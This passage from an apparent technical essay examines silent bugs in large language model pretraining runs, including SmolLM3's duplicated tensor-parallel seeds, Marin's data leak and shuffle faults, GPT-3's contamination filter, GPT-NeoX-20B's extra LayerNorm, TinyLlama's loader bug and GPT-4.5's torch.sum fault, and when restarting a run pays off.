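The team had tested each change in architecture and data before the launch, so it next examined the training software. That software had few untested differences from SmolLM2's, and the most obvious was tensor parallelism. Hugging Face's published configuration file for SmolLM2 specifies 256 data-parallel copies and no tensor parallelism.

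To test this suspicion, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's architecture, data and settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. A model of this size fits on one GPU, so it doesn't need tensor parallelism. The version with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores.

A difference like this does not always mean there is a bug. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* reports that the validation loss of a reward model, which is trained to score answers, ranged from 0.586 to 0.604 depending on how many GPUs the model was split across. NVIDIA attributes the variation mainly to how the calculations are divided and recombined. Hugging Face's case is convincing because the engineers found a specific error and tested a fix. They compared the weights from the two runs, found that the tensor-parallel ranks were using identical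 seeds, changed the seeds and repeated the experiment. This time the two versions matched in both loss and benchmark scores.

They also trained two models with three billion parameters, one following SmolLM2's recipe and one following SmolLM3's, and compared both with SmolLM2's old checkpoints. As expected, the model with SmolLM3's recipe now did best and the original SmolLM2 did worst. This comparison was a useful check for a second bug, because the 1.7-billion-parameter test could only find errors that tensor parallelism caused.

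### What a shared seed does to a split layer

A simple feed-forward block in a language model multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function f to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by another matrix B. The number of columns in A is the block's inner width. NVIDIA's *Megatron Core User Guide* writes a matrix split by columns as A = [A₁, …, Aₚ], with one piece on each rank. PyTorch's documentation recommends combining this with a split by rows for the following matrix, so that each rank holds a piece of A and the matching piece of B. With two ranks, the output of the block is:

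Z = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each rank calculates one of these terms, and the ranks then add them together. In the backward pass, both ranks receive the same signal G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. The gradients for the weights on rank i are:

- for Bᵢ: f(XAᵢ)ᵀG
- for Aᵢ: Xᵀ[(GBᵢᵀ) ⊙ f′(XAᵢ)], where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries and f′ is the slope of f

X and G are the same on both ranks, so the gradients can differ only if the weights do. If A₁ = A₂ and B₁ = B₂ at the start, the ranks calculate equal gradients, and AdamW keeps equal running averages of them. Clipping and weight decay also treat both ranks alike, so the weights are still equal after the update and, by the same argument, after every later step.

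The smallest example has one inner unit on each rank. Let the input be 1, let f leave positive numbers unchanged, and start both ranks with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. Each rank outputs 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, for a total of 0.4. If G is −1, meaning the output should rise, the gradient is −0.4 for each a and −0.5 for each b. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes both ranks to a = 0.54 and b = 0.45. The output rises to 0.486, so the block has learned, but its two units are still identical.

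When the copies match, the output is 2f(XA₁)B₁. A block with half the inner width could produce the same output if its output weights were twice as large. The team was therefore using the memory and arithmetic of a full-width block to get the abilities of one half as wide. The same applies to attention, which training software usually splits by heads (units that each look up information from earlier tokens in their own way), so half of the heads would duplicate the other half.

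Identical pieces also make the block's output larger before any training. The sum of n independent random terms with mean zero has a typical size proportional to √n. If only n/2 terms are independent and each counts twice, the typical size is proportional to 2√(n/2), about 41 percent larger. Comparing activations with those of an unsplit model before the first training step could therefore have caught the mistake.

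### How well the prediction fits

If every split layer had half its nominal width, SmolLM3 would have had about 1.5 billion distinct weights. The true number would be a little higher because the embeddings would not stay duplicated. Training software usually divides embeddings among ranks by token, so two that start out equal belong to different tokens and soon receive different gradients.

SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion weights, so the prediction agrees with the report that the two models performed similarly. It also fits Hugging Face's judgment that continuing would have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost. The playbook claims only that correlated starting weights affected convergence. If the bug had only slowed learning, the model might have caught up eventually, but permanent duplicates would limit how good it could become. The similar plateaus favor permanent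 duplication, though a trillion tokens is early to judge where an 11-trillion-token run will level off. However, SmolLM3's better data should have put even a half-width version slightly ahead of SmolLM2.

Equal seeds produce equal pieces only if each rank generates just its own piece and all ranks draw their random numbers in the same order. According to *Source code for olmo_core.nn.transformer.init*, Ai2's OLMo-core library fills a full-sized matrix with random numbers and then copies out each rank's part, so the parts differ even with a shared seed. Nanotron, the library used to train SmolLM3, evidently generated the pieces separately, since changing the seeds fixed the problem.

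The copies might also have separated during training. Dropout would do this if each rank switched off different units, although with a shared seed both ranks might well switch off the same ones. Rounding could also separate them. The first GPU of each pair averages its gradients with the first GPUs of the other pairs, and the second GPUs do the same. If the two groups add their numbers in a different order, the results can differ in the last digits. Because a wider block can generally fit text better than a narrower one, training might amplify these tiny differences and slowly recover some of the lost width. In that case, the real loss was less than half the width.

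Subtracting one rank's weights from the other's in the trillion-token checkpoint would settle the question. The playbook doesn't report this measurement.

### The one-line fix

The engineers added each rank's number to the seed. With a base seed of 42, for example, the two GPUs in a pair would use 42 and 43. The first GPUs in all the pairs still share a seed, because all 192 copies of the model have to start out identical.

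Some weights must also start out identical within a pair, because the software doesn't split every layer. NVIDIA's *core.tensor_parallel.random*, part of the Megatron documentation, describes separate random states for these purposes, including one that is the same on all the GPUs that share a model and another that differs between them. If a library used only the differing state, any unsplit layer with random starting weights could begin with mismatched copies, like BLOOM's LayerNorm weights after they had drifted apart. LayerNorm gains would still start out identical, because they aren't set randomly.

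### Why the trial runs missed it

The team ran more than 100 ablations, trial runs that change one part of the recipe to measure its effect. Most architecture tests used a one-billion-parameter model on a single machine without tensor parallelism, so the bug could not occur in them.

The three-billion-parameter ablations did use tensor parallelism, so they had the bug. But each ablation compared two versions of a model that both had it. If the bug lowered both sets of scores by about the same amount, the better design still scored higher. The results looked reasonable, and the team says it hadn't thought of testing tensor parallelism itself. The runs were also short, using at most 100 billion tokens, less than one percent of the planned training.

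The bug may still have affected the choice of optimizer. In tests with one billion parameters, two newer optimizers, Muon and AdEMAMix, reached a lower loss than AdamW. With three billion parameters they diverged more often, and the team chose AdamW. Hugging Face says the parallelism bug may have caused the extra divergences but has not confirmed it. If it did, the restarted run still used an optimizer that the team might otherwise have rejected. A tensor parallelism bug also distorted some of the results in Meta's early tuning of OPT-175B.

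A direct test of tensor parallelism would have taken little compute. The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, so the two 1.7-billion-parameter runs must have taken less than a day. If they shared 192 GPUs, the number the playbook lists for part of the debugging, and speed was inversely proportional to model size, neither run could have processed more than about 200 billion tokens. The same test before the launch would have taken at most 4,600 GPU-hours, compared with about 20,000 for the trillion tokens that the team discarded.

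### Restart or patch

The playbook lists 46,080 GPU-hours for the reset and debugging (three days on 384 GPUs and four days on 192), a sixth of the 276,480 it lists for the main run. Diagnosis took a day at most, so much of the remaining time probably went to the discarded training and the confirmation runs.

Hugging Face advises deciding whether to restart or continue a run based on the problem's severity and cause. The seeding error was a strong case for restarting because half the weights had started out wrong and the model was already performing like a much smaller one. The playbook recommends trying to fix many other problems, especially loss spikes, during the run.

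It also recommends quick workarounds when a deadline is close, such as borrowing a proven data loader instead of repairing a broken one, but warns that too many shortcuts make the code hard to maintain. The borrowed loader is a mild example of the downside of shortcuts, since it introduced the noisy loss.

The case for restarting also depends on how much training is already done. If the team had noticed the problem halfway through, restarting would have wasted more than 110,000 GPU-hours, and a repair would have been much more attractive. The derivation above suggests adding a little random noise to one of the two copies, which would break the symmetry so that training could make them different. The model would have spent its first half as a narrower network and then grown to full width. The playbook doesn't mention trying this, and the result might have been worse than a fresh start. At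 one trillion tokens, there was little reason to take that risk.

After the restart, the rest of pretraining was fairly uneventful apart from machine failures. Another silent bug appeared later, when the team was training the model to be a chat assistant. The code that prepared the training conversations had deleted every system message, the instructions for how an assistant should behave. The team found the bug by chatting with intermediate checkpoints, a practice it recommends for finding faults that benchmark scores don't reveal.

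## Marin: errors recorded in public as the runs went on

Unlike Hugging Face, which described SmolLM3's bugs after finishing the model, Marin posts its experiments while they are still running, so outsiders can spot a bug before the staff do. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project in 2024. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it had one full-time employee until mid-2025, when it joined Open Athena, the organization that now runs it.

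Each Marin experiment has its own discussion page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* indexes these pages and, for many of them, includes a link to loss curves and a one-line conclusion. According to the Google Open Source Blog, the project also logs the settings, code version and datasets behind each run.

### Corrections during the 8B run

Marin trained its 8-billion-parameter model on about 12.7 trillion tokens without a fixed recipe, changing the data and settings during the run, sometimes to correct mistakes. At 2.7 trillion tokens, Hall realized that the model was still using Llama 2's settings for encoding token positions, although Marin had meant to copy Llama 3.1. He corrected them without restarting, and the loss spiked briefly. Marin attributes the spike to the correction but did not investigate. The attribution is uncertain because the team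 had also tripled the batch size and raised the learning rate by 70 percent at about the same time.

Hall then made a mistake in a measurement. To get steadier test results, he had the software keep a moving average w̄ of the weights w:

w̄ ← 0.995w̄ + 0.005w

The average covers the model's weights over roughly the last 200 steps. Hall set it up the wrong way round, which presumably swapped the two coefficients and made the average almost identical to the latest weights. Both scored about the same until the error was fixed, after which the average scored consistently better. The error did not harm the model, because training never used the average.

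A third problem took longer to understand. While Marin was testing longer cooldowns, final phases in which the learning rate falls towards zero, the training loss slowly began to rise. Resetting the optimizer and removing weight decay did not help. Marin's *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill*, a report begun during these tests, records the team's next guess, that the loss rises whenever the learning rate falls below a certain floor. The team stopped the next cooldown above the supposed floor, but the loss rose anyway. When the team finally logged the norms of the weights, they saw that the final layer, which scores each possible next token, was growing out of control. Adding z-loss, the penalty Ai2 also used, solved the problem. This was an instability rather than a bug, because the code had worked as intended.

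### Loss spikes and a missing safeguard in the 32B run

The 32-billion-parameter model's loss spiked far more often. In spring 2025, Liang posted the loss curve, and outsiders replied with conflicting advice. The Marin team recalls that some thought the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were harmless as long as the loss recovered.

The team tightened gradient clipping and then added a cap on the size of the optimizer's updates. It also skipped unusually large updates, following a tip from Luca Soldaini, who had worked on OLMo 2. These measures may have softened the spikes but did not stop them. At about step 80,000, or 2.68 trillion tokens, the loss jumped and did not return to its previous level.

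Marin then changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm to the weights from step 80,000, and continued training. In attention, the model compares a query vector q with a key vector k by calculating q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. If both vectors double in size, the result quadruples, and the model can end up attending to a single token. QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling both vectors first. After the change, the loss caught up within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. Ai2 had already adopted QK-Norm for OLMo 2, but Marin had left it out because its 8B model and a 70B trial had been stable without it.

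During this episode, a bug also left the cap on updates off between roughly steps 74,000 and 80,000, for up to 200 billion tokens. Marin thinks this may have made the instability worse, but doesn't explain how anyone noticed the bug. The team restarted the run with the cap working and its records of past updates restored. The run was stable for a few thousand steps, then began spiking again. The missing cap therefore probably wasn't the only cause, although running without it could already have damaged the weights.

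### Test questions in the final data mixture

Marin began the 32B model's cooldown at step 160,000, after 5.36 trillion tokens. This attempt, called Bison, added higher-quality text to the mixture. The resulting model did well on most benchmarks but scored only 54.7 on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, about 22 points below OLMo 2 32B, the weakest model in the comparison. Marin's own 8B model had scored 61.3. Bison's score looked much more reasonable when the prompts were formatted differently, which led the team to investigate.

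The Marin team found that Dolmino, Ai2's collection of late-stage training data, included a file of GSM8K test questions. The team had changed its code to leave the file out, but the training job used a copy of the data that had been prepared before the change and was still on the cluster.

Leaked questions normally raise a score, but Marin concluded that they had lowered Bison's on GSM8K. The benchmark's answers repeat each calculation in angle brackets, as in 16−7=<<16−7=9>>9, and the leaked answers did not. In Marin's explanation, the model had learned the questions without the brackets, so it assigned the brackets a very low probability when they appeared in the prompts and did worse as a result. Ai2 raised OLMo 3's GSM8K score by removing leaked test data, which supports this explanation. But Bison also did poorly on MATH, a harder benchmark that Marin had no reason to think was contaminated,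 so contamination may not explain all of its weakness in mathematics.

The team discarded the cooldown, 1.07 trillion tokens or a sixth of the final model's total, and started again from step 160,000. The second attempt, Mantis, scored 69.1 on GSM8K. This gain doesn't measure the harm done by the leak, because mathematical text also made up about 15 percent of Mantis's mixture, compared with 5 percent of Bison's.

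Marin now checks all its training data for benchmark questions. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes a program that removes any document sharing 13 consecutive words with a benchmark. It removed 13.7 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent of the collection. This method should catch GSM8K questions however the answers are formatted, unless the program partly fails, as GPT-3's filter did.

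### How a regular shuffle keeps documents together

Near step 190,000, at about 6.37 trillion tokens, Bison's training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, but the validation loss did not change. If the model had become unstable, both should have changed, so the team suspected the training text. The team had not altered the data mixture, but staff had already begun to wonder whether their shuffling method was putting related text together.

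That method used a simple formula:

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

At position x in training, the software reads item p(x) = (ax + b) mod N, where N is the number of items in the dataset, a and b are fixed whole numbers, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If a and N have no common factor, it reads every item exactly once. The formula is fast to compute, and the software doesn't have to store the shuffled order. The drawback is that items read consecutively are always a places apart in the original list, wrapping around at the end.

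Suppose 12 documents are stored by source. Numbers 0 to 3 are recipes, 4 to 7 are court rulings and 8 to 11 are computer code. The model reads them in batches of four, and b is 3:

- With a = 5, the batches are 3, 8, 1, 6; then 11, 4, 9, 2; then 7, 0, 5, 10. Every batch contains all three kinds of text.
- With a = 11, the batches are 3, 2, 1, 0; then 11, 10, 9, 8; then 7, 6, 5, 4. The model reads only recipes, then only code, then only court rulings.

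Moving forward 11 places in a list of 12 is the same as moving back one, so the second "shuffle" reads the list backward. In a list of millions, a randomly chosen step would rarely be this bad, but it could still produce a milder pattern. If a is slightly more than half of N, for example, the software alternates between two parts of the list, moving slowly through each.

For Mantis, Marin switched to a Feistel network, a method borrowed from cryptography. It splits the binary form of an item's number into a left half L and a right half R. In each round, R becomes the new left half, and L XOR F(R) becomes the new right half. F is a scrambling function that depends on a key, and XOR gives 1 wherever two bits differ.

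Document 6 is 0110 in binary, which splits into 01 and 10. If F turns the right half, R, from 10 into 11, the new right half is 01 XOR 11 = 10. R becomes the new left half, so the result is 1010, or document 10. Each round is reversible because anyone with the key can recalculate F(R) from the new left half, so two documents never end up in the same position. After several rounds, neighboring numbers are no longer a fixed distance apart.

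The shift did not recur in Mantis, and the Google Open Source Blog credits the new shuffle with fixing it completely. The shuffle is the most likely explanation, but Mantis also had a different data mixture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the shuffle's effect. A more direct test would be to use the old formula to list the documents the model read around step 190,000, but the retrospective doesn't report one.

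The detection delay depends on when the fault began to do harm. The delay was almost nothing if the ordering was harmless until the shift, but about a trillion tokens if the ordering affected the whole cooldown. The old shuffle was apparently in use from the launch, so the delay could be as long as 6.37 trillion tokens. Marin repeated only the cooldown, so the released model would still have done about five-sixths of its training with the old shuffle.

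### Testing before the 535B run

Marin's next large run went much more smoothly. Its 535-billion-parameter model, a mixture of experts that uses 23 billion parameters for each token, finished training on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes it as the largest open and live training run in history. About two weeks after the launch, Hall called its progress almost boring. The project had ten full-time staff by then.

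The Marin team had looked for bugs before the launch. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) recommends running the hardware as much as possible in the month before launch and checking many plots by hand, because the greatest risk came from problems nobody had thought to test for. In about one trial run in ten, or roughly once every 10,000 steps, the norm of the final layer's weights suddenly collapsed. The layer was split across GPUs, and the code sometimes calculated its norm incorrectly, so the team rewrote the calculation. At the same rate, the bug could have occurred about 39 times in the full run, which took about 390,000 steps at 46.1 million tokens per step.

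Marin also published a prediction of the model's final performance before training it. Two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had finished within 1 percent of their predicted loss. SmolLM3's team had no such prediction of how low its loss should be. However, a run can finish within 1 percent of its predicted loss and have a substantial fault. If loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, a figure from early scaling studies, a 1 percent higher loss is equal to wasting nearly a fifth of the compute. Marin bases its predictions on smaller runs, so a bug present at every size would already be included in the forecast.

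### Whether outsiders found any of the faults

The table shows how each bug came to light.

| Fault | First visible sign | Who or what caught it | Tokens trained by then | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong position settings (8B) | none reported | Hall | 2.7 trillion | corrected during training |
| Reversed weight average (8B) | averaged and latest weights scored alike | not stated | 2.7 to 3.8 trillion | corrected during training |
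| Update cap switched off (32B) | not stated | not stated | not stated | restarted with cap and its records restored |
| GSM8K test questions (32B) | very low GSM8K score | comparison with other models | up to 6.44 trillion | cooldown repeated with different math data |
| Weak shuffle (32B) | training loss shifted, validation loss did not | staff watching the curves | 6.37 trillion | cooldown repeated with Feistel shuffle |
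| Wrong norm calculation (535B) | final layer's norm collapsed | staff checking plots | none, found before launch | calculation rewritten |

None of these accounts credits an outsider with finding a bug. Outsiders commented on the 32B model's spikes, and Marin thanks six people by name for advice, but the spikes were already visible in the plot Liang posted. Working in public brought the team more suggestions for dealing with a known instability, but there is no evidence that it helped them find any bug sooner.

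This may partly reflect how few outsiders were closely involved. Feuer (2026) says in *Post-Training in the Open* that the October 2026 release of Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model, was the first to include substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford University. The contributions Feuer describes improved the model's later training, for example by teaching it to correct its own mistakes.

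The GSM8K leak would also have been hard to find from the public code. The corrected version left out the test file, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the cluster was still using the old data.

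## GPT-3, GPT-NeoX-20B and TinyLlama: errors that stayed in the finished models

Marin discarded more than a trillion tokens of training partly because test questions had leaked into its data. OpenAI found a similar leak in GPT-3's training data and kept the model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, finished GPT-NeoX-20B with an unintended extra component in every layer. The developers of TinyLlama, a small model from Singapore, fixed a faulty data loader a third of the way through training and continued without restarting.

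### GPT-3's filter

Much of GPT-3's training text came from the web, where many benchmark questions also appear. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe a filter that was supposed to remove them before training:

1. The software searched the training documents for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark the team planned to use. It ignored runs that occurred in more than ten documents, since most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate.
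2. It cut out each matching run with a 200-character window around it, then discarded any remaining piece shorter than 200 characters.
3. If the cuts left more than ten pieces, it removed the whole document.

An earlier version of the filter deleted a document after a single match with a test set. The team relaxed this rule because a whole book could be deleted if a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line from it. The final filter failed on long documents such as books. The relaxed rule may have introduced the bug, but this is a guess, because Brown and colleagues don't identify the faulty code.

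OpenAI's researchers found the bug through a second search for overlaps between the benchmarks and the training text. They don't say when they found it, so it could have gone undetected for up to the full 300 billion tokens of training. The second search needed only the text, not a trained model, so running it on the filtered data before training began could have exposed the bug in time to fix it.

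### Estimating the damage

OpenAI left five benchmarks out of its GPT-3 results because they were almost entirely in the training data. Four were based on Wikipedia and one on children's books.

For the rest, the team flagged every question that shared a run of words with any training document. The length of the run was 8 to 13 words for most tests. The team then compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged, "clean" questions with its score on all of them. If d is the flagged share, the two differ by:

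all − clean = d · (flagged − clean)

A leak can therefore distort a benchmark seriously only if it affects many questions and also makes them much easier. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Flagged share | Score on flagged questions | Score on clean questions | Score on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 93% | 37.0 | 29.5 | 36.5 |
| Winograd | 60% | 90.2 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
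| PIQA | 29% | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| HellaSwag | 2% | 86.2 | 79.2 | 79.3 |

The team found substantial genuine leakage in LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel, but GPT-3 did almost as well on the clean passages. For DROP, the overlap is less serious than it looks, because the matching documents contained the passages that the questions refer to but none of the questions or answers.

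The team marked two results with an asterisk. One was for Winograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Of its 273 items, 132 were in the training data in a different format. The main text gives the share of items flagged for overlap as 45 percent, but the counts in the appendix work out to 60 percent. With so few questions, chance could easily produce the four-point gap between scores on flagged and clean items.

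The gap on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, is about six times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. But the flagged questions may have been easier. Brown and colleagues favored this explanation, though they could not prove it, because a model one twenty-fifth the size, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop on the clean questions.

The method's main weakness is that clean questions may be easier or harder than the others. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), on Google's FLAN model, repeats this caveat and gives an example. Only 61 of DROP's 9,536 questions counted as clean for FLAN, which scored 47 percent higher on them than on the full set. GPT-3 had scored about a fifth lower on its own clean DROP questions. Neither result is a usable estimate of the effect of leakage.

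Later evidence supports the asterisk on PIQA. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that contamination raised scores substantially on PIQA and HellaSwag, but hardly at all on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, even though 52 percent of it was contaminated. Llama 3 trained on different data, so these estimates don't apply directly to GPT-3, but they suggest that the effect of contamination depends heavily on the test, and that OpenAI was right to examine each one separately.

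The bug probably did little harm to the model, because books are useful training text whether or not a benchmark quotes them. It made some of OpenAI's benchmark results unreliable, but OpenAI dealt with most of that problem by dropping or marking a few scores.

### GPT-NeoX-20B's extra LayerNorm

EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 A100 GPUs for 150,000 steps, or about 470 billion tokens. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, explain that each layer runs its attention and feed-forward parts side by side and adds the results, which reduces communication between GPUs. They copied this design from an earlier model, GPT-J, in which both parts share one LayerNorm. With x as the layer's input, the intended output was:

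x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₁(x))

Because of an oversight in the code, the model computed this instead:

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

LN₂ has its own gains and biases, which training can adjust independently of LN₁'s. Across the 44 layers, these add about 540,000 weights, or 0.003 percent of the model.

The team noticed the error "much too far into training to restart". Black and colleagues don't give the step or the date, or say how the team found it. The loss is unlikely to have revealed it, since the model trained normally. A list of the model's weights would have shown two LayerNorms in each layer instead of the one in the design.

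Small-scale experiments after the discovery found no difference in performance between the two versions. This is what the algebra predicts, because a matrix can compensate for different gains in the LayerNorm before it, as in BLOOM and BloombergGPT, and a bias can do the same for different LayerNorm biases. A LayerNorm first standardizes its input to x̂, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies by gains g and adds biases b. The feed-forward part next multiplies by a matrix W and adds a bias c:

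W(g₂ ⊙ x̂ + b₂) + c

If this part had to use LN₁ instead, multiplying each column of W by the matching g₂/g₁ to get a new matrix W′, and changing the bias to c + Wb₂ − W′b₁, would keep the output exactly the same. The shared version can therefore compute everything the separate version can, as long as no gain in LN₁ is zero.

Although the two versions are algebraically equivalent, they could learn at different speeds because the optimizer adjusts gains and matrices separately, so the experiments were worth running. Because the equivalence holds at any size, it is reasonable to expect the experiments' result to carry over to 20 billion parameters.

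Other developers have since used two LayerNorms on purpose. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), on models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, describes the same arrangement, chosen to stay close to the standard design, and notes that the two can be merged after training. The arrangement made the models harder to convert to other file formats, and the team switched to a single LayerNorm for Falcon-7B, which it trained later. EleutherAI's error caused a similar practical problem, since anyone who rebuilt GPT-NeoX-20B from the intended design would get wrong outputs, but publishing the mistake largely solved it.

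### TinyLlama's faults

A group at the Singapore University of Technology and Design began training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 1 September 2023. The group used 16 A100 GPUs, planned to go through about 950 billion tokens of text roughly three times, and published its code and live loss curves. In *TinyLlama*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report faults in the learning-rate scheduler and in data loading.

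TinyLlama's scheduler was supposed to lower the learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.00004. The project's introductory page, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, calls the fault "a minor bug" and refers to a discussion titled "Minimum learning rate", opened by a user called artnoage. The title suggests that the minimum was wrong, but the size of the error is unclear. The discussion has a lower number in the Ecosyste.ms list than a request for the one-trillion-token checkpoint, so the team probably knew of the problem within the first month.

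The data-loading fault was more serious. The TinyLlama team explained in a public apology that a shuffling bug had kept about 35 percent of the data from loading correctly, and that the model might have seen some of the rest more than once per pass. Community members had reported the bug. The Marin team credits no outsider with finding a bug in its accounts of its own runs, so TinyLlama is better evidence that training in public can help find bugs.

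The team stopped the job, corrected the code and resumed from the one-trillion-token checkpoint. The bug was probably reported in October, between the release of that checkpoint on 1 October and the next one on 4 November. If the bug was present from the start, the model had trained with it for at least a trillion tokens. If the missing 35 percent had never loaded, those tokens would have come from only about 620 billion tokens of text, each used 1.6 times on average. The problem was fairly mild because the run was meant to repeat its data anyway, and the model could still train on the missing text later.

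The TinyLlama team made another correction while rebuilding the dataset after a move to new servers. It removed a line of code that had been inserting too many end-of-sequence tokens, the markers that show where a text stops. Training and validation loss both fell noticeably. The drop in training loss is hard to interpret, because removing the extra markers changed what the model had to predict. The team kept the old validation set, so the drop in validation loss is better evidence of improvement, though it doesn't show which of the two repairs was responsible.

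### Before and after the repairs

The project tested its checkpoints on seven commonsense benchmarks. The scores below come from a copy of its results on uithub and, for the retrained version 1.1, from Zhang and colleagues.

| Version | Tokens | Average score | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 trillion | 50.22 | 52.54 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 trillion | 51.29 | 53.68 |
| 1.0 | 2 trillion | 51.64 | 54.63 |
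| 1.0 | 2.5 trillion | 53.86 | 58.96 |
| 1.0 | 3 trillion | 52.99 | 59.20 |
| 1.1 | 2 trillion | 53.63 | 61.47 |

Repairing the data loader produced no obvious jump in the average score, which rose by about one point over the next half-trillion tokens, compared with about two over the previous half-trillion. The largest gain came between 2 and 2.5 trillion tokens. The project linked the gain to a discussion of why the loss calculation did not ignore the token that marks the beginning of a text, but described this only as a possible explanation. The later fall in the average came almost entirely from one test, BoolQ, where the score dropped by more than five points.

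For version 1.1, the TinyLlama team corrected the faults and trained a new model from scratch. It also cut training from three trillion tokens to two, changed the mixture of data and used larger batches at the end. The new model's average commonsense score was 0.64 points higher than version 1.0's at the end of training, but slightly lower than version 1.0's at 2.5 trillion tokens. On four problem-solving tests, the average fell from 19.87 for version 1.0 to 19.44 for version 1.1.

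The comparison therefore can't show how much harm the bugs did. They may have wasted computing time, since the new version reached about the same level with a third less training, but the new recipe could also explain this. Some of the other changes clearly affected the results. The average on Chinese tests fell from 53.37 to 47.46, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because version 1.0's code data had included some Chinese text.

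### When a restart pays

Restarting a run after finding a bug is worthwhile only if the bug would in effect waste a larger share of the computing budget than the team has already used. Continuing gives a model about as good as a bug-free one trained on the budget minus the wasted share, while restarting gives a bug-free model trained on whatever budget is left. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after using about 9% of the budget, when the bug was removing much of the model's size advantage.

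For GPT-NeoX-20B, h was close to zero, so a restart would have been a mistake at almost any stage. The team didn't know this when it noticed the error, because the small tests came later. At the speed Black and colleagues report, the run needed at least 58 days of computing, so restarting halfway through would have added about a month.

GPT-3 fits the rule less well, because retraining would have made its scores more trustworthy without improving the model. Retraining would also have been expensive. The original run took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. OPT-175B's cluster could have done that in about 25 days at its best speed, for $1.5 million at the hourly cost in Meta's logbook. OpenAI used older V100 GPUs, so its cost was probably higher. Retraining the seven smaller GPT-3 models to keep the comparisons fair would have added another 14 percent.

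TinyLlama's team had completed about a third of its planned training by the one-trillion-token checkpoint, after 30 days on 16 GPUs. Continuing was sensible because most of the missing text could still be used. The team later restarted from scratch on 64 GPUs, which could process version 1.1's two trillion tokens in 15 days at the original speed per GPU.

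## What OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic have disclosed

TinyLlama's users could follow its loss curve and read its code, and some of them found a bug. Outsiders can't do this with the largest runs. OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic have released narrower accounts instead of full logbooks. OpenAI released a recorded conversation about one model, and ByteDance published a paper on a debugging system. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released records of their models' pretraining loss.

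### GPT-4.5 and a faulty sum

In April 2025, OpenAI released a conversation with three of the people who built GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary that quotes the recording, describes a project that took about two years and involved hundreds of people. The team did several large trial runs before the full run, which it spread over more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough GPUs.

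The engineers expected bugs. One said a run was very unlikely to start without any, and the team usually launched with many known problems unresolved to avoid unreasonable delay. It had built monitoring tools to tell hardware faults from corrupted data and programming errors, but the signals were noisy, and one speaker compared interpreting them to reading tea leaves. Asked how often a run looked really bad and then turned out fine, the team said about half the time.

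During the GPT-4.5 run, a bug in torch.sum, the PyTorch function that adds up numbers, caused several open problems. Their symptoms were so different that they seemed to have different causes, and when the engineers voted on the possible explanations, the correct one got the fewest votes.

The vote was reasonable, because almost everyone who uses PyTorch uses torch.sum, so someone should have found a serious bug in it long before. But such functions often run different code for different inputs, and this bug was on a path that most users probably never reach. OpenAI used torch.sum only in corner cases, because it had written most of its GPU calculations in Triton, a separate language. Someone found the cause by reading through the code paths and noticing that OpenAI's run reached this one.

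Fixing the bug resolved all the outstanding problems. This is plausible because the bug was in addition, and a training program adds numbers in many unrelated places. Engineers investigating each symptom separately would have had little reason to suspect a shared cause.

The speakers said the team kept looking for the cause as a matter of discipline, on the principle that a run should not contain unexplained crashes. The fault crashed the job only once every hundred or every thousand steps, which they called very easy to dismiss, because a job can restart from a checkpoint. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, an article from Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, describes the consequences as silent correctness failures. Both descriptions can be true if the bug sometimes crashed the job and sometimes silently returned a wrong number. The crashes may have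 led the team to discover the bug.

A fault this rare is slow to diagnose by experiment. Suppose a job crashes at random once every 1,000 steps on average, and the engineers try a fix that does nothing. The chance of seeing no crash in the next n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 percent for 1,000 steps and 5 percent for 3,000. Testing each suspected cause could therefore take thousands of steps, whereas reading the code used no GPU time.

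### Step 3,080 at ByteDance

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, ran into a similar bug and has described it in much more detail. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a debugging system that the University of Michigan and ByteDance developed together. Its main example is a run on about a thousand GPUs, training a model that handles both images and text. A little over 3,000 steps in, something looked wrong. Expert developers spent five days repeating the run, changing settings and swapping kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU), but made no progress.

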